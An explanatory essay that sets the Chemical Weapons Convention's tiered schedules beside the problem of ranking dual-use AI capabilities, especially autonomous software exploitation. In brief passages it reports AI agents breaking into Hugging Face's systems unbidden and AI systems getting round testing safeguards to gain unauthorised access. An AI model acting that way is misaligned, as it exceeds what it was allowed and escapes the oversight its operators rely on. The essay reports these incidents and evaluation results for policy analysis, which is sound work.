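# Why wide legitimate use makes it hard to rank AI capabilities the way treaties rank chemicals

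## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into tiers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in Paris in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the treaty and sends inspectors to chemical plants. Much of the text deals with industrial plants, because many chemicals that can poison people, or be used to make a poison, are also used to make plastics, dyes, pesticides and medicines. For that reason the treaty bans no chemical outright, not even the most toxic, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Introduction to Industry Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004). The treaty's drafters instead ranked the dangerous chemicals and attached heavier duties to the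 higher ranks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention ranks chemicals by weighing how well each would serve as a weapon against how much legitimate industry uses it. Governments now want to rank what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do in a similar way. Several of the abilities that worry them, such as writing software or reasoning about biology, are widely used for ordinary work.

### The guidelines for the three schedules

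A schedule is a list annexed to a treaty, and the duties set for that list apply to every item on it. The annexes bind members as firmly as the main articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Article by Article*. The Convention has three schedules, each with a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, the ingredients used to make them. An entry may name one chemical or a family of chemicals with related structures.

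Ahead of the lists, the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* has a page of guidelines, which are the listing criteria for each schedule. Side by side they look like this:

| Factor | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record as a weapon | Developed, produced, stockpiled or used as one | No such factor | Produced, stockpiled or used as one |
| Risk to the treaty's purpose | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "a risk" |
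| Toxicity and other properties | "would enable" use as a weapon | "could enable" it | "might enable" it |
| Place in making a weapon | Precursor in the final single stage of making a toxic chemical on Schedule 1 | Precursor in a final-stage reaction for a chemical on Schedule 1 or 2A, or important in producing one | Important in producing a chemical on Schedule 1 or 2B |
| Legitimate use | "little or no use" for permitted purposes | "not produced in large commercial quantities" for them | "may be produced in large commercial quantities" for them |

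The hazard weakens from left to right, from "would" to "could" to "might", while the commercial-use criterion in the bottom row loosens. The two rows agree for most chemicals. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats, pairs each precursor with the weapon it leads to and the goods that industry makes from it. It lists the goods as "Nothing" for all four precursor entries on Schedule 1. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) rightly describes the schedules as "roughly" following commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

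The Convention's guidelines for scheduling chemicals set no thresholds. Members must take the listed factors "into account" when they consider whether a chemical belongs on a schedule, but they need not find every factor present, and the text gives no weights for settling conflicts between them. A history as a weapon, for instance, counts towards both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3, in nearly the same words. Armies used both mustard gas and phosgene in the First World War, yet mustard gas is on Schedule 1 and phosgene is on Schedule 3. A chemical can also have legitimate uses and still be on Schedule 1. Saxitoxin, a poison from algae, is on it, but members later exempted shipments of 5 milligrams or less from the usual advance notice when the purpose is medical or diagnostic.

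The schedules only identify the chemicals that members must declare and inspectors may check. Under the annex, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The treaty defines those through the general purpose criterion (unrelated to "general-purpose AI"), which makes any toxic chemical a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Using a chemical as a weapon is therefore unlawful even if the chemical has a low rank or is unlisted. The drafters could place lighter controls on widely used chemicals because the ban still applied to them.

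### Duties and quantities

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the greater the risk from a chemical and the less useful it is for peaceful purposes, the lower the quantity at which a company must start reporting. The Bureau is less reliable on the criteria for the schedules. It describes Schedule 2 chemicals as ones that industry may produce in large commercial quantities, which is the opposite of the treaty's wording. The thresholds below come from the Verification Annex, whose text is in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

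| Class | Example | Declaration | Inspection | Notice and length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Above 100 g a year at a facility, for research or medicine; any amount for protective purposes | Every declared facility, systematically, with instruments on site | Depends on the risk at each facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, for inks, dyes and plastics | Above 1 tonne a year (part B); 100 kg or 1 kg (part A) | Above 10 tonnes (part B); 1 tonne or 10 kg (part A) | At least 48 hours' notice; up to 96 hours |
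| Schedule 3 | Triethanolamine, for personal care and car products | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes | At least 120 hours' notice; up to 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Acetone, a common solvent | Above 200 tonnes a year in all, or 30 tonnes of one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes, on either count | At least 120 hours' notice; up to 24 hours |

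Schedule 1 comes closest to a prohibition. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* allows a state to keep these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. The state may never hold more than one tonne of them in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. It may produce them at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. It may also approve one other site for protective work and others for research or medicine, each limited to 10 kg a year. It may send the chemicals abroad only to another member, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on.

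The Schedule 2 thresholds cover processing and consumption as well as production. The 1 kg threshold applies only to the incapacitating agent BZ. A company must declare at one-tenth of the quantity that gives inspectors the right to visit, as the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) explains to British firms. Inspectors then check that the quantities match the declaration, that nobody has diverted the chemical to a weapon, and that the site holds no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical. Members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only among themselves, but they may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members if the receiving government certifies the end use.

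Controls also depend on a chemical's concentration. According to the Bureau's 2004 description, US rules generally exempted mixtures with less than 30 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

The tier below the schedules is a very large group called unscheduled discrete organic chemicals. These are carbon compounds, such as acetone, that are not on the lists and have their own name and structure. The category excludes carbon's oxides (such as carbon dioxide), its sulfides, and metal carbonates. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* also leaves out sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. The OPCW picks sites to inspect at random, with weightings for geography and for what it knows about each plant. A country can receive no more than 20 inspections a year, and usually fewer, across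 these sites and Schedule 3 sites combined.

Inspectors visit solvent makers because their plants have "versatile production capabilities", according to the British guidance of 2016. Equipment that makes a harmless organic compound one month might make a nerve agent the next, so inspectors look for Schedule 1 chemicals. In this bottom class, acetone matters only as a sign of a plant that could produce something more dangerous. This is the part of the treaty that most resembles the problem with AI.

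### What an AI capability is

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. Developers run it on very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it performs well. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same model may translate a letter, correct a spreadsheet formula and explain how a virus enters a cell. People in the field call the most advanced models "frontier" models.

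A capability is anything a model can do when someone tries to make it, whatever people normally use the model for. If a company trains its model to refuse a request or puts a filter in front of it, the capability remains for anyone who gets around those safeguards. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper, became an early reference point for dangerous capabilities. GovAI's summary of the paper gives as examples designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists automated software development, research in chemistry and synthetic biology, and text and video generation as capabilities open to misuse. These sound less sinister, and companies also sell them as products.

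Almost everything in the verification tables depends on a substance's weight. A plant that makes 31 tonnes of triethanolamine exceeds a threshold that a plant making 29 tonnes does not. An AI capability has no comparable quantity because it is not used up. A model that can find a flaw in a program can do so again for the next user, and anyone who obtains a copy of its parameters can run it elsewhere. Counting users or requests is possible, but it measures how much people use a capability, not how dangerous it is.

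Dangerous AI capabilities are also harder to detect than chemicals. A laboratory can test a sample for sarin, but AI developers may not know what to test for. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives three reasons for regulation, the first being that dangerous capabilities can be unexpected and difficult to detect. The others are that developers struggle to control a model once it is in broad use, and that models can spread fast enough for people to evade the safeguards.

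Even a known capability varies with the tools around a model and how many copies work together. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites a study in which a team of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, achieved a 4.3-fold improvement over single agents on a test of software vulnerabilities. This is one result on one benchmark, but it means that a regulator who tests a model in a simple setup may put it in too low a tier, and that the right tier may change after release even if nobody alters the model.

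The closest AI equivalent to a chemical's weight is the computing power used to train a model. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, existing rules such as the EU AI Act and companies' own safety frameworks have relied on computing power and certain capability levels as signs of risk. Computing power can be counted, but it describes what went into training, much as the 100-litre limit describes a reaction vessel. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power may differ in what they can do.

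### The calls for capability thresholds

The main argument for drawing lines anyway, made by the Centre for Future Generations, is that reasonable but imperfect thresholds protect the public better than having no standards while waiting for certainty. A threshold here is a measurable point at which a particular dangerous scenario becomes possible. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many leading companies committed to publishing safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. So far, each company has been free to choose its own thresholds.

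Heads of government took up the demand on 21 September 2026, when Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. The call cites AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call the same day in a post reproduced in Asianet Newsable's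 *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The call leaves the thresholds undefined. The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that it is also not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at that stage. An institution can convene states when a threshold is reached only if someone has already defined that threshold, as the guidelines and tonnages do for chemicals. Two days after the call, the heads of two leading AI companies asked the UN Security Council for some of the groundwork for defining such thresholds. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models.

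On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers in Paris and online, where they produced the Paris appeal for AI safety. Its backers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, focusing particularly on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, give access to qualified independent evaluators and build in ways of interrupting a model.

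According to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), six states signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and civil society groups also signed. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary took part, but the British, Japanese and US governments did not sign. The French communiqué had no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews (2026) reported, and Britain planned to return to the subject during its 2027 G20 presidency.

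Shared tests would let governments compare AI models, but governments would still need a rule for turning a result into a tier. The chemical schedules offer one that has worked in practice, which is to weigh the hazard against the legitimate use. A nerve agent goes on the top list because it is very hazardous and has little legitimate use. The rule is harder to apply to an AI capability that could do great harm but that very many people use every day, because its hazard would put it in the top tier and its use would put it in the bottom one. Governments would then have to decide whether to rank it by how much extra help it gives an attacker, how bad and lasting the harm would be, how far the system acts on its own, what someone uses it for, or who gets access to it.

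## Chlorine, phosgene and ketamine: substances in mass use

Treaties dealt with dangerous substances in everyday use long before AI. Chlorine is a poison gas and also one of the world's most heavily used industrial chemicals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves it off all three of its schedules. The convention puts phosgene, another poison gas with a large market, on the lowest schedule, and saxitoxin, which laboratories need to test seafood, on the highest. Governments argued over a similar case when China asked them to restrict the anaesthetic ketamine under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances.

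### Why chlorine is on no schedule

Germany released chlorine on the battlefield in 1915, and over the next three years the two sides in the First World War used 17 different toxic agents, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A century later, chlorine was used as a weapon again in Syria. The OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of it on apartment buildings in Douma on 7 April 2018. The gas killed 43 people whom investigators identified and affected dozens more. In a later report, described in Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*, the OPCW blamed the same air force for dropping chlorine near a field hospital outside Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

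Chlorine fits the guidelines for Schedule 3 well. Armies have used it, it can kill, and industry makes it in very large quantities. Yet it is not listed. In *What is a chemical weapon?*, posted on his blog The Trench soon after the Douma attack, disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders gave two reasons. The first was that no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed chlorine would ever again be a weapon of choice. The second was that the world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, which in his view made any system of verification or inspection impossible.

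The negotiators' forecast was wrong. By itself, it also does little to explain why they left chlorine off the list, because they listed phosgene, another gas used in the First World War.

The argument from volume is better, though "impossible" overstates it. A plant must declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes in a year. Zanders puts the world's annual use of chlorine at 55 million tonnes, or 30 tonnes about every 17 seconds. But the threshold applies to each plant separately, so the size of the world total does not rule out declarations. Governments could have set a higher threshold for chlorine, or inspected a random sample of plants, as they do with the makers of unscheduled organic chemicals.

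Declarations would have revealed very little. The Office of Technology Assessment expected companies' reports under the treaty to have a margin of error of a few percentage points. One per cent of 55 million tonnes is 550,000 tonnes. Even at a single plant making 100,000 tonnes a year, one per cent is 1,000 tonnes. The attack on Douma used two cylinders, and their loss would not show up in records with that margin of error.

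Chlorine also falls outside the treaty's class of unscheduled chemicals subject to declaration, because that class covers only carbon compounds. A plant that makes only chlorine therefore has no output to declare to the OPCW.

### The general purpose criterion

Dropping chlorine on people is still a use of chemical weapons, because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, in Article II, does not depend on the schedules. The Trench stresses that the definition starts from prohibition and then makes exceptions. Applying it to a substance takes three steps.

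The first step is to decide whether the substance is a toxic chemical. Article II defines this as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. Chlorine easily qualifies, and so do a great many ordinary products. Precursors come under the same rule.

Next comes the purpose for which someone holds it. The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

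- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The types and quantities of chemicals held must also be consistent with the permitted purpose. A waterworks may keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but disinfection would not explain a stock a hundred times larger than it could ever use. A paint factory with a flask of sarin would fail on type, because making paint does not require sarin.

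The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its intended use, so a cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful until someone intends to drop it on an apartment building. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, this rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, so the drafters did not have to predict every future weapon. They guessed wrong about chlorine, which left a gap in the inspections but not in the ban. The EU AI Act applies a related idea when it sets duties according to what an AI system is for.

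Zanders wrote that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the criterion, and that this informs some of its positions, including on chlorine. The treaty's text goes against that reading, since its annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

The criterion provides no basis for routine inspection before a violation. An inspector who visits a declared plant works from a list of chemicals, a stated quantity and an address. The OPCW has none of these for chlorine, and inspectors cannot detect intent by taking samples. A member that suspects another of cheating may request a surprise visit, called a challenge inspection, but it needs grounds for suspicion first. The Office of Technology Assessment listed advance warning of a country's intent to break the treaty as one of the main functions of verification. For chlorine, that warning would have to come from elsewhere, such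 as intelligence services.

In practice, investigators start work after an attack. Those investigating Kafr Zeita interviewed dozens of witnesses, analysed samples and studied satellite images. The OPCW took almost five years to name those responsible for the Douma attack. It blamed Assad's forces for Kafr Zeita only after he had lost power, at least eight years after the cylinder fell.

### Phosgene and the claim that chemical weapons are not dual-use

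The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals Schedule 3* has 17 entries, beginning with phosgene and ending with triethanolamine. Four are toxic chemicals and 13 are precursors. Phosgene is itself dangerous, whereas triethanolamine, an ingredient in personal care and car products, is listed because it can be used to make nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and cyanogen chloride despite their mass use in industry, but it puts them in the tier with the lightest duties. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, armies used these highly toxic gases in the First World War, and by 1993 industry was making them in "millions of tons" a year. A plant can make 25 tonnes of phosgene a year, a large amount for a war gas, without having to declare it.

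Unlike Schedule 2, Schedule 3 also requires only manufacturers to declare their plants, with imports and exports reported separately. A company that buys phosgene domestically and uses it up does not have to declare its plant for that use. For the more common chemicals, then, plant declarations cover only the makers, who are fewer than the users.

Phosgene is a useful test of the claim in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) that chemical weapons "themselves are not dual-use", meaning that they have no civilian application, while many of the precursors, equipment and plants used to make them do. The paper proposes a system for halting the training of very powerful AI models by restricting access to computing power, and takes the Convention as one of its precedents.

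This is a fair description of sarin but not of phosgene, because factories buy the same gas that armies fired at each other, and nobody has to convert it. The same is true of hydrogen cyanide and chlorine. One could defend the sentence on legal grounds, since a toxic chemical held for a peaceful purpose is by definition not a chemical weapon. But that makes it true of every substance, so it doesn't help in deciding which ones to control.

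Al Ramiah and colleagues see a "strong analogy" between controlling chemical precursors and controlling computing power, which they regard as perhaps the most practical place to limit what AI can do. Controlling precursors is attractive when the dangerous and useful products are different substances made from shared ingredients, because a government can let an ingredient go to a dye factory and stop it from being made into a nerve agent. Phosgene is both the dangerous product and the useful one, so restricting its ingredients would restrict both uses. They acknowledge that harmful and legitimate uses can be hard to tell apart, and they have other reasons for focusing on computing power, chiefly that it is measurable. But their proposal is still modelled on the easier part of the chemical treaty, where the dangerous and useful products are different.

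### Saxitoxin: a legitimate use in the top tier

Algae produce saxitoxin, and shellfish that filter seawater store it in their tissue. People who eat the shellfish can die. In 1998 there was no specific antidote, and more than 30 countries were monitoring shellfish for the poison. The only internationally accepted test used mice and had to be calibrated with pure saxitoxin, according to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998). One supplier shipped the pure toxin in units of 360 micrograms.

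Saxitoxin is on Schedule 1, so after the Convention entered into force in 1997, the sending and receiving governments both had to give 30 days' notice before any international shipment. Standards that had once arrived within days could now take six or eight weeks. Because toxic algal blooms are unpredictable, a laboratory could run out just when it most needed to test. Countries that could not purify their own radioactively labelled saxitoxin could no longer get it, and some research on antidotes stopped completely. A group of scientists at the OPCW seminar signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk and that shipments of less than 5 milligrams would meet the urgent needs.

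Members then amended the rules on transfers, with effect from 31 October 1999 (OPCW, 2000). Saxitoxin stayed on Schedule 1, but the exemption for small medical and diagnostic shipments lets both governments give notice as late as the moment of transfer (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Countries have since made their own adjustments. US importers must give three days' notice for these small shipments instead of the usual 45 (eCFR, *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals*). Canada lets people possess shellfish and algae that naturally contain saxitoxin without a licence, provided that nobody extracts it (Department of Justice Canada).

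The amendment worked because testing needs very little saxitoxin. Five milligrams is about 14 of the supplier's units, and the seminar's report put the quantities needed for monitoring far below a single lethal dose. Members could therefore tell a food laboratory from a weapons programme by the weight of toxin involved. There were also few laboratories, so the market for saxitoxin was always far smaller than the market for phosgene. But the amendment came two and a half years after the treaty took effect, and until then the top tier's restrictions hindered people trying to prevent poisonings.

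### Ketamine: an anaesthetic and a recreational drug

In March 2014 China proposed adding ketamine to Schedule I, the most restrictive of the four schedules in the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015) explains that the treaty divides such a decision between two bodies. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses the substance, and its findings are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". The Commission, made up of UN member states, then decides whether to list it, taking into account economic, social, legal and administrative factors. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, members weigh the hazard and the commercial use together.

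In December 2015, WHO's expert committee advised against any international control of ketamine, for the fourth time since 2006. WHO (2015) said that ketamine abuse did not pose a global threat to public health, and that control could limit access to the only anaesthetic and painkiller available in large parts of the developing world. Scholten, a former secretary of the committee, made a stronger claim in *Extended Fact Sheet on ketamine scheduling*. He wrote that surgeons in most of the rural developing world, where over 2 billion people live, had no other anaesthetic for essential operations, and that placing ketamine on any schedule would leave patients there without one. WHO's wording is the safer guide, because Scholten's claim is a forecast and doesn't account for how much lighter the lowest schedule is than the highest.

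The advice raised the question of whether the Commission could list a substance against WHO's recommendation. The UN's lawyers thought it could, as long as it had considered all the relevant factors, though they stressed that their view was not definitive. They reasoned that WHO's authority extends only to medicine and science, and that the treaty gives the Commission the power to add a substance. The treaty's official Commentary, published in 1976, however, states that the Commission has no authority to control a substance if WHO finds that it lacks the dangerous properties the treaty describes.

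The Global Drug Policy Observatory's *The ketamine controversy, continued* sided with the Commentary. On its reading, a substance must first pass a threshold, and only WHO can decide whether it has, which involves weighing the substance's addictive and harmful properties against its medical usefulness. Economic and social arguments are considered afterwards. The Commission had several times refused to schedule substances that WHO wanted scheduled, but the lawyers cited no case in which it had scheduled one that WHO wanted left off, so past practice does not settle the matter.

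According to the American Veterinary Medical Association's report *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine*, China reduced its request to Schedule IV, the least restrictive schedule, at the Commission's meeting in March 2015. The Commission deferred a decision and asked WHO for more information. That December, WHO again advised leaving ketamine uncontrolled.

Leaving a substance off the list matters more under the drug treaty than under the chemical one. Chlorine is on no schedule, yet using it as a weapon still breaches the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drug treaty applies its controls to the substances on its schedules and has no equivalent of the general purpose criterion, so control of an unlisted drug is left to each country's own law. A weight limit like the one for saxitoxin would not have helped, because the same vial can be used in surgery or recreationally. The members had to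 choose between the two uses, and by deferring the decision they in effect gave priority to surgery.

### Why the chemical schedules could cope

The chemical treaty has had to deal with only a few poisons in mass use. Only four of the 17 entries in Schedule 3 are toxic chemicals in their own right. Negotiators could therefore consider each difficult substance separately. They put phosgene in the lowest tier, made a special rule for small parcels of saxitoxin, and left chlorine out of the tiers.

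Chemicals can also be measured in tonnes, and companies were already doing this before the Convention existed. Each US chemical manufacturing plant had to file a yearly inventory of its use and releases of 317 toxic chemicals, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. At one manufacturer with some 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people spent most of their time supplying environmental and statistical data to regulators. The Convention still required different figures at shorter notice and covered some chemicals that the existing rules did not.

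The makers were also identifiable, and many were organised. The 180 members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association owned more than 90 per cent of US production capacity. Diplomats from the treaty negotiations met representatives of companies with about 95 per cent of the world's capacity at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Two years later the industry proposed extending inspections to every plant able to make chemical agents or their precursors, partly to spread the burden beyond Western countries. The negotiators widened the regime, but by less than the industry had proposed.

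Small firms were much harder to reach. Early in 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their duties under the treaty, but only 110 took part. Inspectors could also expect to visit only about one plant in 550 each year. Preliminary estimates put about 1,000 US plants above the declaration threshold for Schedule 3 and at least 10,000 above the one for unscheduled organic chemicals, and there would be no more than 20 visits a year across both groups. Inspections at that rate might deter a government from hiding a weapons programme in an ordinary factory, but they would not catch every misuse.

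Chlorine, too, is made in measurable quantities at identifiable plants, but the schedules still could not control it, because an attacker needs only a tiny share of what industry makes. The treaty could work despite that gap while chlorine was an exception. If most of the poisons that worried the negotiators had been made on a similar scale, routine inspections would have been unlikely to find anything, and enforcement would have depended on investigating attacks after people had died.

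## Writing code and finding software flaws: the chemical criteria applied to AI

AI models write and correct software, and the same skill lets them find the flaws that attackers use to break into computers. The hazard of this skill suggests a strict tier, while its legitimate use suggests a lenient one. Chlorine posed a similar problem for the chemical treaty's negotiators, but it was an exception among the poisons they had to rank, whereas writing software is one of the main things people pay AI to do.

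A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make the program do things its owner doesn't want. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists.

### How dangerous the skill is

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on this task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. Mythos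 Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level break-in exercises, which no model could do before April 2025.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

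These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the level above "High". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, the first model to do so.

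A model qualifies as Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems, meaning systems whose makers have added extra layers of protection. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

One of OpenAI's tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have met the flaws in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another from memory and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during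 the test it found and used two zero-days.

OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some common research tools and a goal, but no advice. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In a similar test on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

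An outside testing company, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI refers to "many well-protected systems" when explaining the Critical label, but the expert tests it has described in detail cover one unnamed browser and one unnamed operating system. The label is a cautious judgement by the company that sells the model. Still, a model that can break into an up-to-date browser without advice is dangerous enough for the argument here.

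### How many people use it

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September 2026, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). It had 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). More than 100 million people now pay for the service, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products.

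Most of these people probably never ask for code, so the total overstates how widely AI's software skills are used. Software companies provide more direct figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its own software, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells coding tools and has an interest in high numbers, and other firms report less. Microsoft's chief executive put the share at about 30 per cent in April 2025, and Salesforce's figure was similar, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a study in the journal *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions that US programmers posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

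People also use these tools for much of the working week. Users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Security teams use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in this work with recent models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes for the flaws it had used, and sent the findings to the software's makers.

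### Going through the three schedules

When the chemical guidelines are applied to this skill, "toxicity" corresponds to the power to break into systems, "a chemical weapon" to a working attack, and "commercial production" to ordinary use of the model.

The OPCW's guidelines for Schedule 1 begin with a chemical's record as a weapon. AI models' record as weapons is debatable. During a test earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but nobody had ordered them to.

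The next factor is a high risk to the treaty's purpose, which any one of three conditions can establish. One is that a chemical has properties that would enable its use as a weapon. Software skill meets this condition against weakly defended networks, according to AISI's evidence, and against at least some hardened software, according to OpenAI's. Another is that a chemical can be the precursor in the final stage of making a weapon. Astra meets the equivalent condition because it produced a working exploit from a stated goal, with no work left for an expert.

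The remaining condition is that a chemical is closely related in structure to one already on Schedule 1 and has comparable properties. For AI, a similar condition could allow new versions of a listed model to be added without a fresh argument each time. But closely related models may differ a good deal. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name and were about a month apart, yet only the later one could finish Cooling Tower.

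Schedule 1's last factor is "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Software skill clearly fails it.

A skill that meets the hazard test for Schedule 1 also meets the weaker test for Schedule 2. The commercial-use criterion again excludes it from the schedule, because a company trains a model only once but then serves it to millions of customers.

For Schedule 3 the hazard test is weaker still, and wide use is no obstacle. Software skill fits here, in the same tier as phosgene:

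| Factor | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record as a weapon | Debatable | No such factor | Debatable |
| Risk and harmful properties | Met | Met | Met |
| Place in making an attack | Met | Met | Met |
| Legitimate use | Not met | Not met | Met |

The result depends on how governments read the factors. If they require limited legitimate use for every entry on the higher schedules, software skill could never rise above Schedule 3, the lowest tier. Even a model able to shut down a country's power grid would stay there as long as enough people used it for ordinary work. If governments instead treat a high enough hazard as sufficient by itself, the skill would go on Schedule 1, where the rules are strict enough to stop most of the ordinary use.

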